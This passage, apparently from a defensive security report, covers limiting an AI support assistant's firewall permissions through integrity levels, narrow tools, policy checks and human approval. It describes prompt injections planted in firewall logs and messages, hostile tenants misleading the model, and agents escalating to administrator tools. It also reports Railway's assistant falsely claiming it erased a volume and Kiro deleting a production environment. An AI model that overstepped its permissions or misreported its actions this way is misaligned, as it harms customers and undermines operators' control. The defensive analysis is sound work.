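| The company's own instructions | min(2, 2) = 2 | The shared list, the customer's rules, the chat |
| The customer's message | min(2, 1) = 1 | The customer's rules, the chat |
| A log entry with a browser name that a stranger chose | min(1, 0) = 0 | The chat only |

After the assistant reads the customer's message, it has only the customer's permissions. After it reads the log entry, it has even fewer, which protects an honest customer from text planted by a stranger. In Tenet's demonstration, the same rules would have prevented the DNS change once the agent had read the blocked request.

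Biba also proved that the protection holds over any number of steps. Suppose one agent reads the log and writes a report, and another reads the report and edits the firewall. An agent that has read something can have a level no higher than that of what it read, and can write only to targets at or below that level. The level therefore never rises along the chain, and text from level 0 can't reach the rule list through any number of intermediaries. A further rule prevents a program from calling on one with a higher level, so the agent that read the log couldn't ask a more privileged agent to make the change.

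Each tenant has rights that the other 39,999 lack, so real permissions can't be ranked in a single order. Biba allowed for this by adding compartments to the levels, so that the minimum of two levels contains only what both have in common. If the assistant is helping one tenant and reads text that another tenant wrote, it keeps only the rights they share, which include none over firewall rules.

The levels must depend on where the text originally came from. If the company assigned level 2 to the whole log because its own firewall wrote the file, the browser names in it would count as trusted text, and the policy would protect nothing.

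This policy makes the assistant much less useful. A customer who can't reach his site wants the assistant to find out why and then fix it, but once the assistant reads the log to diagnose the problem, it loses the power to fix it. Nearly all log entries are harmless, but reading a harmless one also removes the assistant's privileges. Biba himself wrote, in a report that MITRE published, that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, because a program can lock itself out of its work by reading, and only a restart restores its level.

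Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, judges that only Biba's strict integrity policy had much lasting influence. It forbids trusted programs to read any less trustworthy data, which would suit a log-reading assistant even less than the low-water-mark policy. The low-water-mark idea survived in LOMAC, an access-control module for the FreeBSD operating system. *MAC_BIBA(4)*, in the BSD Kernel Interfaces Manual, explains that LOMAC permits the read and downgrades the reader.

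The hosting company can restore much of the assistant's lost usefulness by controlling what it reads. Ordinary code can extract the source address, time and rule number from the log and leave out the browser name and all other free text. Strictly speaking, this breaks Biba's policy, because a stranger's request still produced those values. The company would be assuming that an address in a fixed format can't carry an instruction, which is reasonable, although a forged address could still mislead the assistant about who was attacking. If a case needs the full log, one agent can read it and explain it to the customer, and another agent that hasn't seen the log can handle the unblocking.

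The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent's permissions accumulate. When a tool server refuses a request for lack of a scope, MCP advises the client to request the new scope together with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. Tabata (2026) defends this approach in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, noting that agents have long tasks whose needs change along the way.

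An agent that gains permissions as it works has the most authority late in a task, when it has probably read the most text from outsiders. MCP doesn't record what a model has read, so the operator must keep that record. AWS considers it a mistake to widen an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating whether the request was legitimate. A hosting company's support desk knows its few tasks in advance, so it has little need to let the assistant request more permissions.

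### The customer's own firewall and the shared one

A customer can delegate only the authority he has. If he rents a server with its own firewall, he can already edit the firewall's rules in a control panel. Those rules protect only his server, and he bears most of the harm if he opens the wrong port. An agent that acts with his permissions saves him time but gives him few new powers. The provider still has some stake in his choices, since an intruder who takes over his server can use it to send spam or attack others.

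Railway's assistant comes close to this arrangement. It works in the customer's dashboard on the customer's own services, and Abdelwahab writes that it holds all destructive operations until the user reviews them. He says it manages services, diagnoses failures and proposes code fixes, but he does not describe it as editing firewall rules. Railway does let a team's administrators stop other members from opening public TCP proxies, which make a service reachable from the internet.

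One customer's complaint suggests that the review step can protect data even when the assistant's messages are wrong. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a post on Railway's support forum, danniel-porto (2026) reported that the assistant claimed to have erased a damaged volume and advised looking for a backup. Railway's automated reply said the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", which meant Railway had never applied them. If the reply was right, the data was safe and only the assistant's message was false. The evidence is thin because it consists of a forum post and a bot's reading of some screenshots.

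The hosting company's firewall is harder to divide up because a single list contains both kinds of rule. The rule that blocks 203.0.113.7 affects one customer's site, and the company could reasonably give that customer permission to remove it. The rule that blocks the attacking range, 198.51.100.0/24, covers every site on the platform.

If the customer's address were in that range, he might ask for an exception for his own site only. But his site may run on the same server as other tenants' sites, and an attacker who broke into it would already be behind the firewall. The customer has no authority over the platform-wide rule, so no token issued in his name should be able to override it. An assistant that makes the exception anyway is using the company's authority because someone in a chat asked it to.

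## How narrow should the tools be, and what should check each call?

A token issued in the customer's name keeps the assistant away from other tenants' sites and the platform-wide rules. But on the customer's own site, the assistant can still do anything the control panel allows, which may include opening port 22 to the whole internet. The hosting company can remove most of the remaining risk by giving the model a much narrower tool and checking every call to it against a policy.

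In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that software should authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting the agent for a whole session. Before the call, the software can't consider the exact action together with who asked for it and what the model has read.

### Where an operator can set limits

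An operator can start with the list of tools the model sees. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) treat that list as a security control. If an assistant like OWASP's email summariser can see a tool for sending mail while it reads an attacker's message, only the model's refusal can stop a planted instruction from triggering that tool. Removing a tool from the list helps only if the software that runs tool calls also rejects calls to unlisted tools, because a model can name a tool it hasn't been shown.

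Limits on timing let an agent use a powerful tool late in a task but not early. Iyer and Babu's system gives each tool a risk level and reveals a risky tool only when the task requires it and trusted software has recorded a necessary fact, such as that the user confirmed the recipient. In simulated tasks repeated with seven hosted models, injected text could not trigger the hidden high-risk tools, and the agents still completed tasks that needed those tools. The protection failed when Iyer and Babu let injected text record the necessary fact. At the hosting company, the login system therefore has to record that a customer has logged in, and a statement in the chat must not count as that record.

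Iyer and Babu point out that hiding tools does not prevent bad arguments to a tool the agent is allowed to use. Changing "/32" to "/0" in the same call can open the firewall to the whole internet instead of unblocking one address, so an operator also needs to limit arguments.

A tool's output matters too, because the model reads it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can cause that model to count it as an invoice, but it can't pass an instruction to the model that writes the email.

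An agent may also hand part of its work to a sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues expect authority to shrink with each handover, so that no sub-agent can do more than the agent that started it. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose that the sub-agent also inherit the first agent's restrictions. If the first agent has read untrusted text, the sub-agent counts as having read it too, until the operator discards the whole session. Like Biba's rule against calling on a more privileged program, this stops an agent from delegating a step it is forbidden to take itself. The proposal is a design, and they leave open how well it would work in practice.

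### Replacing the rule editor

The assistant's present tool, `edit_rule`, lets the model choose a rule's position, action, source and destination. The company can replace it with a tool that has one argument:

```
request_unblock(address: "203.0.113.7")
```

The address must match the one the chat server observed for the customer's logged-in session. The server must take it from the network connection, because a customer can type any address and forge some of the information his browser sends. The tenant comes from the session, never from the model. The port is always 443, and the new rule expires within 24 hours.

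Since the server already knows the address, the software could fill it in without the model. The advantage of keeping the address as an argument is that the assistant can catch a mismatch. If the customer is chatting from home but asking about his office's address, the address the model supplies will differ from the one the server has, and the assistant can tell him so. Without the argument, the software would silently unblock the wrong address.

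The policy check is short. It stops at the first condition that applies.

```
check(call, session):
  if call.tool is not "request_unblock":             refuse
  if call has any argument other than "address":     refuse
  if session is not logged in:                       refuse
  if call.address is not session.observed_address:   refuse
  if a platform-wide block covers call.address:      refer to staff
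  if session.tenant had an unblock in past 24 hours: refer to staff
  otherwise add this rule:
      allow  session.observed_address/32
      to     the site of session.tenant
      port   443
      until  24 hours from now
```

The software places the exception directly above the block on the customer's site. If the firewall later blocks the address again, the new block goes above the exception, so the exception cancels only the old block. The exception also gives the customer no more access than other visitors have, since the firewall already lets the public reach every site on port 443.

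Suppose the honest customer, number 18204, asks the assistant to unblock his address. Another tenant, chatting from 203.0.113.99, persuades the model to open every site to everyone. A stranger at 198.51.100.23 plants an instruction in the firewall log, and the model reads it while helping customer 18204.

| Request | Tool call the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 18204 asks for help | `request_unblock(address: "203.0.113.7")` | The check adds the rule for his site |
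| A hostile tenant asks for access to all sites | `request_unblock(address: "203.0.113.99/0", site: "all")` | The check refuses the extra argument |
| A stranger's text in the log asks for access | `request_unblock(address: "198.51.100.23")` | The check refuses, since the session's address is 203.0.113.7 |

If the hostile tenant gets the model to drop the extra argument, the check still rejects the call, because "203.0.113.99/0" is not the address of his session. If he also removes the "/0", the call is an ordinary request to reach his own site.

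In both hostile cases the attacker has completely fooled the model, but this doesn't change the result because the check doesn't read the conversation. Repeated attempts get the same answer. The risk is now a mistake in the code. By Meta's account, the Instagram takeovers happened because ordinary software left out a comparison much like the one this check makes between the two addresses.

Each check has to include the session because a call's arguments alone can't establish who is asking. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks the sender's identity for every message. In nine test scenarios, this check stopped five attacks in which someone posed as the agent's owner. A policy that checked only arguments could not distinguish those requests from the owner's.

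Some honest customers will fail the check. A customer whose home connection is blocked may open the chat on his phone, so the server will get the mobile network's address instead. His browser may also reach the chat over the newer IPv6 system and his site over the older IPv4, which gives him two different addresses at once. The company could send him a one-time link to a page outside the firewall and ask him to open it from the blocked connection, so that the server can record that address for his session. But each such exception adds code and another place for mistakes.

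The last condition covers calls that are harmless individually but can do harm when repeated. Suppose a thief has a customer's support login but not the password for the site's administration page. He guesses twenty passwords, the firewall blocks him, and he asks the assistant to unblock his address. Every detail of the call is correct. If each round took a minute and the check ignored earlier calls, he could make 28,800 guesses a day. With a limit of one unblock per tenant in 24 hours, he gets twenty more guesses and then has to go through the staff to be unblocked again.

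### Why the old editor can't stay as a fallback

Agents often choose wrongly between a weak tool and a strong one, even when nobody is attacking them. If the company's engineers kept `edit_rule` for unusual cases and told the model to prefer `request_unblock`, they would leave that choice to the model.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high. Any one of the six could complete the task alone, which human reviewers had confirmed after checks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. The tool descriptions were neutral and did not label any tool as dangerous or recommended. An agent failed a scenario if, within five turns, it used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

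Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. The worst were two small models, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed less than 10%. Most models had some of their highest failure rates on infrastructure tasks, which include cloud services and security operations. GPT-5.2 failed 14.3% of these tasks and DeepSeek-v3.2 failed 46.4%.

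These rates come from tests in which the first call to every low-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, while the high-privilege tools always worked. They do not describe how an agent behaves under normal conditions. In one scenario, a small model tried to enrol a student in a biology course through the ordinary tool and got a message that the service was temporarily unreachable. Instead of trying again, it used an administrator's tool that skipped all the enrolment rules.

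GPT-5.2 usually turned to a stronger tool only after weaker ones had failed. It went straight to a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, or about 1%, but did so in 13 more after trying one weaker tool and in 35 more after trying two. Some human administrators would also use a stronger tool after two failures, so the measure is strict. But temporary errors are common in real systems, and an attacker may be able to cause them by overloading a service. If `request_unblock` times out and `edit_rule` is still available, the model may well use `edit_rule`.

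Yang and colleagues added a security principle to the system prompt, telling the agent to prefer tools with minimal permissions and to retry at the same permission level before using a tool with more permissions. This lowered the failure rate, but the effect weakened after low-privilege tools returned errors.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce the use of overly strong tools. After training to refuse harmful requests, Ministral-8B refused 79.5% of them, up from none, but its use of overly strong tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's use of such tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. Recognising a harmful request is evidently a different skill from choosing the weakest tool that can complete a harmless one.

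Training models specifically to choose low-privilege tools worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalised them for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's rate dropped from 64.9% to 27.0%. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers reached 18.9%, the best result of the three models they trained. Scores on tests of general ability changed little. Using the wrong tool in even a tenth of such cases would be unacceptable for a support assistant if that tool could rewrite the whole firewall, so the company should remove `edit_rule` from the assistant.

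### Fixing the plan before reading the data

The hosting company can write its check in about a dozen lines because its support desk handles few tasks. For agents that handle more varied work, researchers have built general systems that restrict what untrusted text can make an agent do.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they describe designs that limit what an agent can do. In the simplest design, the model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password-change page. The redesigned support assistant is close to this pattern.

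One proposal for chatbots that have to write a reply is to delete the customer's message after the model has chosen the action. For example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the software removes the message, and the model then writes its answer only from the query's result.

An agent with several steps to carry out can commit to a plan before it reads any outside data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this furthest. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. Ordinary software runs the program, and whenever a step requires reading untrusted text, it gives the text to a second model that has no tools. For the support desk, such a program might look like this:

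```
entry  = read_block_log(session)
reason = reader_model("Why was this address blocked?", entry)
request_unblock(session.observed_address)
reply(reason)
```

Text planted in the log can change the explanation the customer receives, but it can't add a step or alter the address in the third line, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the log.

The protection is weaker when an argument has to come from the untrusted text. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added a line to the message that gave his own ID as the daughter's, and the agent gave him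 access. Ji and colleagues present this as a single case and give no success rate. The obvious remedy is a rule about the argument, such as requiring the ID to belong to someone the owner has already registered. The hosting company's check works the same way, by comparing the address with the session.

A fixed plan also rules out tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds. If a user says "do what Alice asks in her email", nobody can list the necessary tools until the agent reads the email. Progent was built for such tasks.

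### Rules over tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules before they reach the tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the arguments and allows or forbids matching calls. One rule might allow a chat message only if the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires. When Progent blocks a call, the model receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

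Different tasks need different rules, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could mislead that model too, so Progent passes every proposed change to a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions contains another. Progent automatically adopts a new policy if it allows only calls that the old one allowed; otherwise, someone has to approve it. In tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

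In the email example, the policy at first allows only a search for Alice's message. After the agent reads her list of tasks, the model proposes adding tools to read recent emails and post a summary, which requires approval. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, so the model may propose adding a tool to send email. That would widen the policy, so Progent can't adopt the change without approval, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

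Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Nasr and colleagues had also used AgentDojo for their attacks on prompt-based defences. The benchmark's original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), defines the attack success rate as the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and benign utility as the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained as useful as before on both.

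Newer models would probably gain less from Progent on the same attacks. *aiAuthZ* tested two models from 2026 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 cases per condition, and neither carried out an attack even without a defence. A rule that allowed payments only to known recipients still blocked seven tool calls that the attacker's text had caused. *aiAuthZ* attributes this to the rule itself, because any policy layer with the same list of recipients would have stopped the same calls. Twenty cases are too few for a precise rate, and results on standard attacks are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. Still, the result suggests that the exact wording of the rules matters more than which product enforces them.

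Progent's automatic policies are designed for cases where the user is honest and the attack is hidden in the data. At a support desk, the user may be the attacker. If a model wrote the policy from the user's request, an attacker could ask for a policy that suits him. The hosting company could still use Progent's rules and solver, but its staff would have to write the policy before the first customer opens a chat.

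### Following information from one tool to the next

The call `request_unblock(address: "203.0.113.7")` is the same whether the customer asked for it or the model got the idea from a log, so a system that checks each call separately can't distinguish the two cases. SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built, also checks what led to the call.

SEAgent attaches labels to every tool, such as whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its operation is and whether its output may contain a stranger's text. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tool, agent or database passed information to which. Before each call it compares the graph with a set of policies. One of them reads, in simplified form:

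```
deny  if information flows from tool A to tool B
      and A returns unfiltered text from outside
      and B writes or executes something
      and B has moderate or high sensitivity
```

This rule would have stopped the DNS change in Tenet's demonstration if someone had labeled the log reader correctly. It also works through any number of intermediary agents, because the policy covers any path from A to B. A policy can also trigger a prompt to the user instead of a refusal.

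On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent 39.14% of the time and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on ordinary tasks from another benchmark, API-Bank. The table shows how many tool calls were correct and how often SEAgent mistook a legitimate task for an attack.

| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | False alarms |
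|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

These are good results, but the evaluation doesn't adequately measure how much SEAgent's protection interferes with legitimate tasks. A system that refused every call would also have an attack success rate of zero. The evaluation also needs SEAgent's task completion rate on AgentDojo, where many legitimate tasks require the agent to read outside text and then act on it. API-Bank contains fewer dangerous-looking combinations, so the strict policy is less likely to interfere there.

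The false alarms came from just two tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to save health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would end the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let an attacker's text reach the sensitive tools. The hosting company would face the same choice with its firewall log, but it can avoid that choice by extracting only the log's fixed fields and leaving out the free text.

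SEAgent allows any call that no policy covers, whereas Progent blocks such calls by default. Allowing them keeps legitimate tasks running when the policy is incomplete, but it is a poor default for a firewall tool. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when outside text prompts them to, but Yang and colleagues' agents exceeded theirs after a lost connection.

### Who writes the policy?

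Every system described so far depends on the quality of its rules or labels, which somebody has to write. For SEAgent, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The two agreed closely overall, but less well on how sensitive each tool was. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the human reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. A wrong label of this kind leaves a security gap that no later check would detect.

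Many companies already have policies written in ordinary language. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns such policies into checks on tool calls. It was tested on AgentDojo with one version each of Gemma and Llama. Without protection, attacks on the banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time with Gemma and 44.1% with Llama. With the checks, no malicious call that AgentDojo counted as a successful attack ran in those tasks. Across the whole benchmark, such calls ran in one test case with Gemma and two with Llama, all in the travel tasks.

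In one of the remaining failures, a travel case, an attacker's calendar event got through because the check was less strict than the written rule it was based on. In another travel case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this. The attack success rate did not count some of the harm. Attackers redirected payments to recipients already on the approved list, and in nine test cases with Llama the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders.

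The hosting company could run into both kinds of failure. Suppose its policy reads "customers may unblock their own address". An engineer or a model has to decide whether "their own" means the address of the current session, any address the customer has used before, or any address the customer claims. Only the first meaning gives the check in the pseudocode. And if the policy doesn't cover addresses within a platform-wide block, a perfect translation won't cover them either. As reported earlier, models often leave out the condition when they write access rules, which is a reason to have a person read the translated check line by line.

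People also have a poor record of keeping permissions narrow. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. One likely reason, given by Saltzer and Schroeder, is that people complain mainly about refusals. If customers on mobile phones complain to the support desk every week, someone will be tempted to drop the address comparison.

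The company can reduce this pressure by testing the check before it takes effect. It could run the check on last year's unblocking requests and review every case where the check and the staff reached different decisions. If the check would have refused honest customers, the company needs another route for them, such as the one-time link. Whenever someone changes a rule, the company can test the check again on the same requests and a set of hostile ones.

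### Permitted calls that do harm together

Rules for single calls can miss harm that arises from a sequence of calls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its own policy layer on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This measures the policy without any help from the model's resistance to attack. In a matched comparison, the results came within two percentage points of Progent's. But in four cases, 22% of the failures that the paper analyses, the attack got through because the policy had no rule against that pair of calls.

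Permissions can also combine across agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing each agent's permissions separately misses what one agent can cause another to do. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. Parisel proposes a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the possible effect exceeds a threshold the company sets and the first agent can either write something the second reads or exchange messages with it. The graph identifies combinations to review, but doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit them. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements.

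Parkinson and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard that forbids certain combinations. One such rule lets a session involve any two of untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something, but not all three. Software can enforce this without analyzing the task, but the rule is crude. A support assistant that reads a customer's message, looks up his account and unblocks his address arguably has all three, so the company would have to split this simple job between separate agents or make an exception. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main problems existing systems have not solved.

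The support assistant's tools could also be risky in combination. Suppose it has a second tool that explains why the firewall blocked an address. An attacker could test an attack on his own site, get blocked, ask which rule caught him and then have the block removed. After enough rounds, he would know how to attack other tenants without setting off the firewall. The limit of one unblock per tenant slows him down, but with a hundred cheap hosting accounts he could run a hundred tests a day. The company could count unblocks across all tenants and make the explanations less specific, though honest customers would then learn less about what went wrong.

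A short list of tools makes such problems easier to find. If the assistant has three tools, to explain a block, request an unblock and open a ticket for the staff, there are nine possible pairs of consecutive calls, including repeated calls to the same tool. Someone can consider all nine in an afternoon. An agent with all 74 of AgentDojo's tools would have 5,476 pairs, not counting different arguments or sequences of three calls.

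## When should a person approve a change, and does approval work?

The hosting company's policy check refers an unblock request to staff if the address is under a platform-wide block or if the tenant would be getting a second unblock within 24 hours. A person has to judge these cases because comparing addresses can't settle them. In experiments, people have approved from a quarter to nearly nine tenths of the harmful actions they reviewed. The company therefore has to be careful about which requests it sends to a person and how it presents them.

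### What six cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is joint guidance on agents from six government agencies in Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, including the NSA, CISA and the NCSC.

The agencies say that the risk an agent can introduce depends directly on its privileges. They advise operators never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to limit each permission to the narrowest possible scope. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If the agent had only been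 able to install patches, the cleanup request would have failed without anyone having to review it.

The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. A person should approve any high-impact action in advance. The agencies' examples of actions where an error could have serious consequences are system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person reviews them. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer it to a person.

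The agencies also say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would seem to leave no high-impact actions to approve. The two pieces of advice are consistent if approval is a safeguard for when an agent's low-risk job leads to a risky step. On that reading, unblocking one address may be a suitable job for the hosting company's assistant, but running the firewall is not.

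The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person be added only when the stakes are high. This recommendation is weaker than the rest. In Tenet's Sentry test, a second agent repeated the attacker's text and made it more credible. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes. The guidance includes no figures on how often agents or people catch a bad action.

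### Which changes need approval?

The agencies advise operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to use here, because an attacker can pick the case that the company thought unlikely. For a firewall, the company can instead ask whether the change could affect other tenants, whether its effects would be hard to undo, whether it lets anyone reach something they couldn't reach before, and whether untrusted text shaped the request.

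A customer's message counts as trusted only for changes to that customer's own site, as in the levels adapted from Biba. If every answer is no, the policy check can decide the request alone. If any answer is yes, the request goes to an employee. A change to a shared rule that opens access needs approval from two employees.

| Proposed change | Could it affect other tenants? | Hard to undo? | New access? | Untrusted text? | Who decides |
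|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unblock the customer's address on his own site for 24 hours, port 443 only | No | No | No | No | The policy check |
| Block an address, on his site only, that the assistant found in the free text of a log | No | No | No | Yes | One employee |
| Open port 22 on his site to his address | Yes, if they share his server | Yes, if someone breaks in | Yes | No | One employee |
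| Let his address through the shared block on 198.51.100.0/24, for his site only | Yes, if they share his server | Yes, if someone breaks in | Yes | Yes | One employee |
| Delete the shared block on 198.51.100.0/24 | Yes | Yes, if someone breaks in | Yes | Yes | Two employees |

The redesigned assistant can make only the change in the top row, but it can pass the others to staff as proposals. Blocking the address from the log looks harmless on the first three questions, but a stranger could have planted the address of the customer's payment service there. The company may not need an approval step for port 22. If its control panel already lets customers open the port, the assistant can send the customer a link to the relevant page so he can make the change himself.

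Ordinary code has to determine the answers to the four questions from the tool call, the login session and a record of what the model has read. Without that record, the code should treat the request as shaped by untrusted text. The test doesn't catch a thief who uses a stolen login to request an ordinary unblock, because the answer to all four questions is no, so the company still needs its limit of one unblock a day.

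Some proposals shouldn't reach an approver at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before some actions but declines certain high-risk ones outright. The hosting company could have its agent decline changes to logging, since no customer needs them.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon and the press disagree about the cause, but both report that the engineer had too much access and that AWS tightened its reviews afterwards.

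The press account comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, the coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild an environment. This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer.

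Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption was brief, affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and drew no customer inquiries. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

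TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live production environment. That detail therefore depends on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

The agent's role matters even though Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Whoever gives an agent broad permissions has to expect it to use them in ways nobody planned. The default approval prompt is also a weak defence, because the public accounts don't establish whether Kiro asked before it deleted anything, and if it did, it would have asked the engineer who had given it the job.

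Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. This remedy makes sense on either account, since a colleague not involved in the plan could have questioned the deletion whether an agent or a person proposed it. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all. Following her advice would leave fewer changes to review.

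### A sound approval, step by step

Suppose customer 18204 is travelling, and his new address, 198.51.100.40, is in the range the company blocks on every site. He asks the assistant to unblock it. The policy check confirms that the address belongs to his session, but holds the call because the block is shared across sites. The software stores the call under a number and returns only a notice to the model that staff will review it.

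Ordinary code then writes the request that the employee sees, taking the facts from the stored call, the session and the current rule list.

```
Request 4471                         lapses at 15:10

Asked by    customer 18204, logged in at 14:02
Change      add one rule above rule 2:
              allow  198.51.100.40/32
              to     the site of customer 18204
              port   443
              until  14:10 tomorrow
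Overrides   rule 2, which blocks 198.51.100.0/24 on all sites
Effect      an address in a range that has sent attacks
            can reach a server that holds 85 sites
To undo     delete the new rule
            (this does not remove an intruder)
```

The model writes none of this, because an attacker who has misled the model could also get it to write a reassuring summary. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with an automated checker for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker, itself a model, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. If the employee needs to read what the customer wrote, the screen should show it separately and label it as the customer's claim.

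The "Effect" line is there because exact details may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what reviewers need to see. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

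Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
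| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with each of the two fullest screens. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, so they link each claim to the events behind it. The hosting company could link its "Effect" line to the shared rule and the list of sites on the server.

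A person can also read the exact text of a request and still miss its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A request to load firewall rules from a named file would hide the rules in the same way, so the approval screen must show them. The "To undo" line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

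An authorised employee approves or rejects the change in an internal system with its own login and second factor. The customer can confirm what he wants but can't approve an exception to a shared rule. Asking for approval in the chat would also repeat ServiceNow's mistake.

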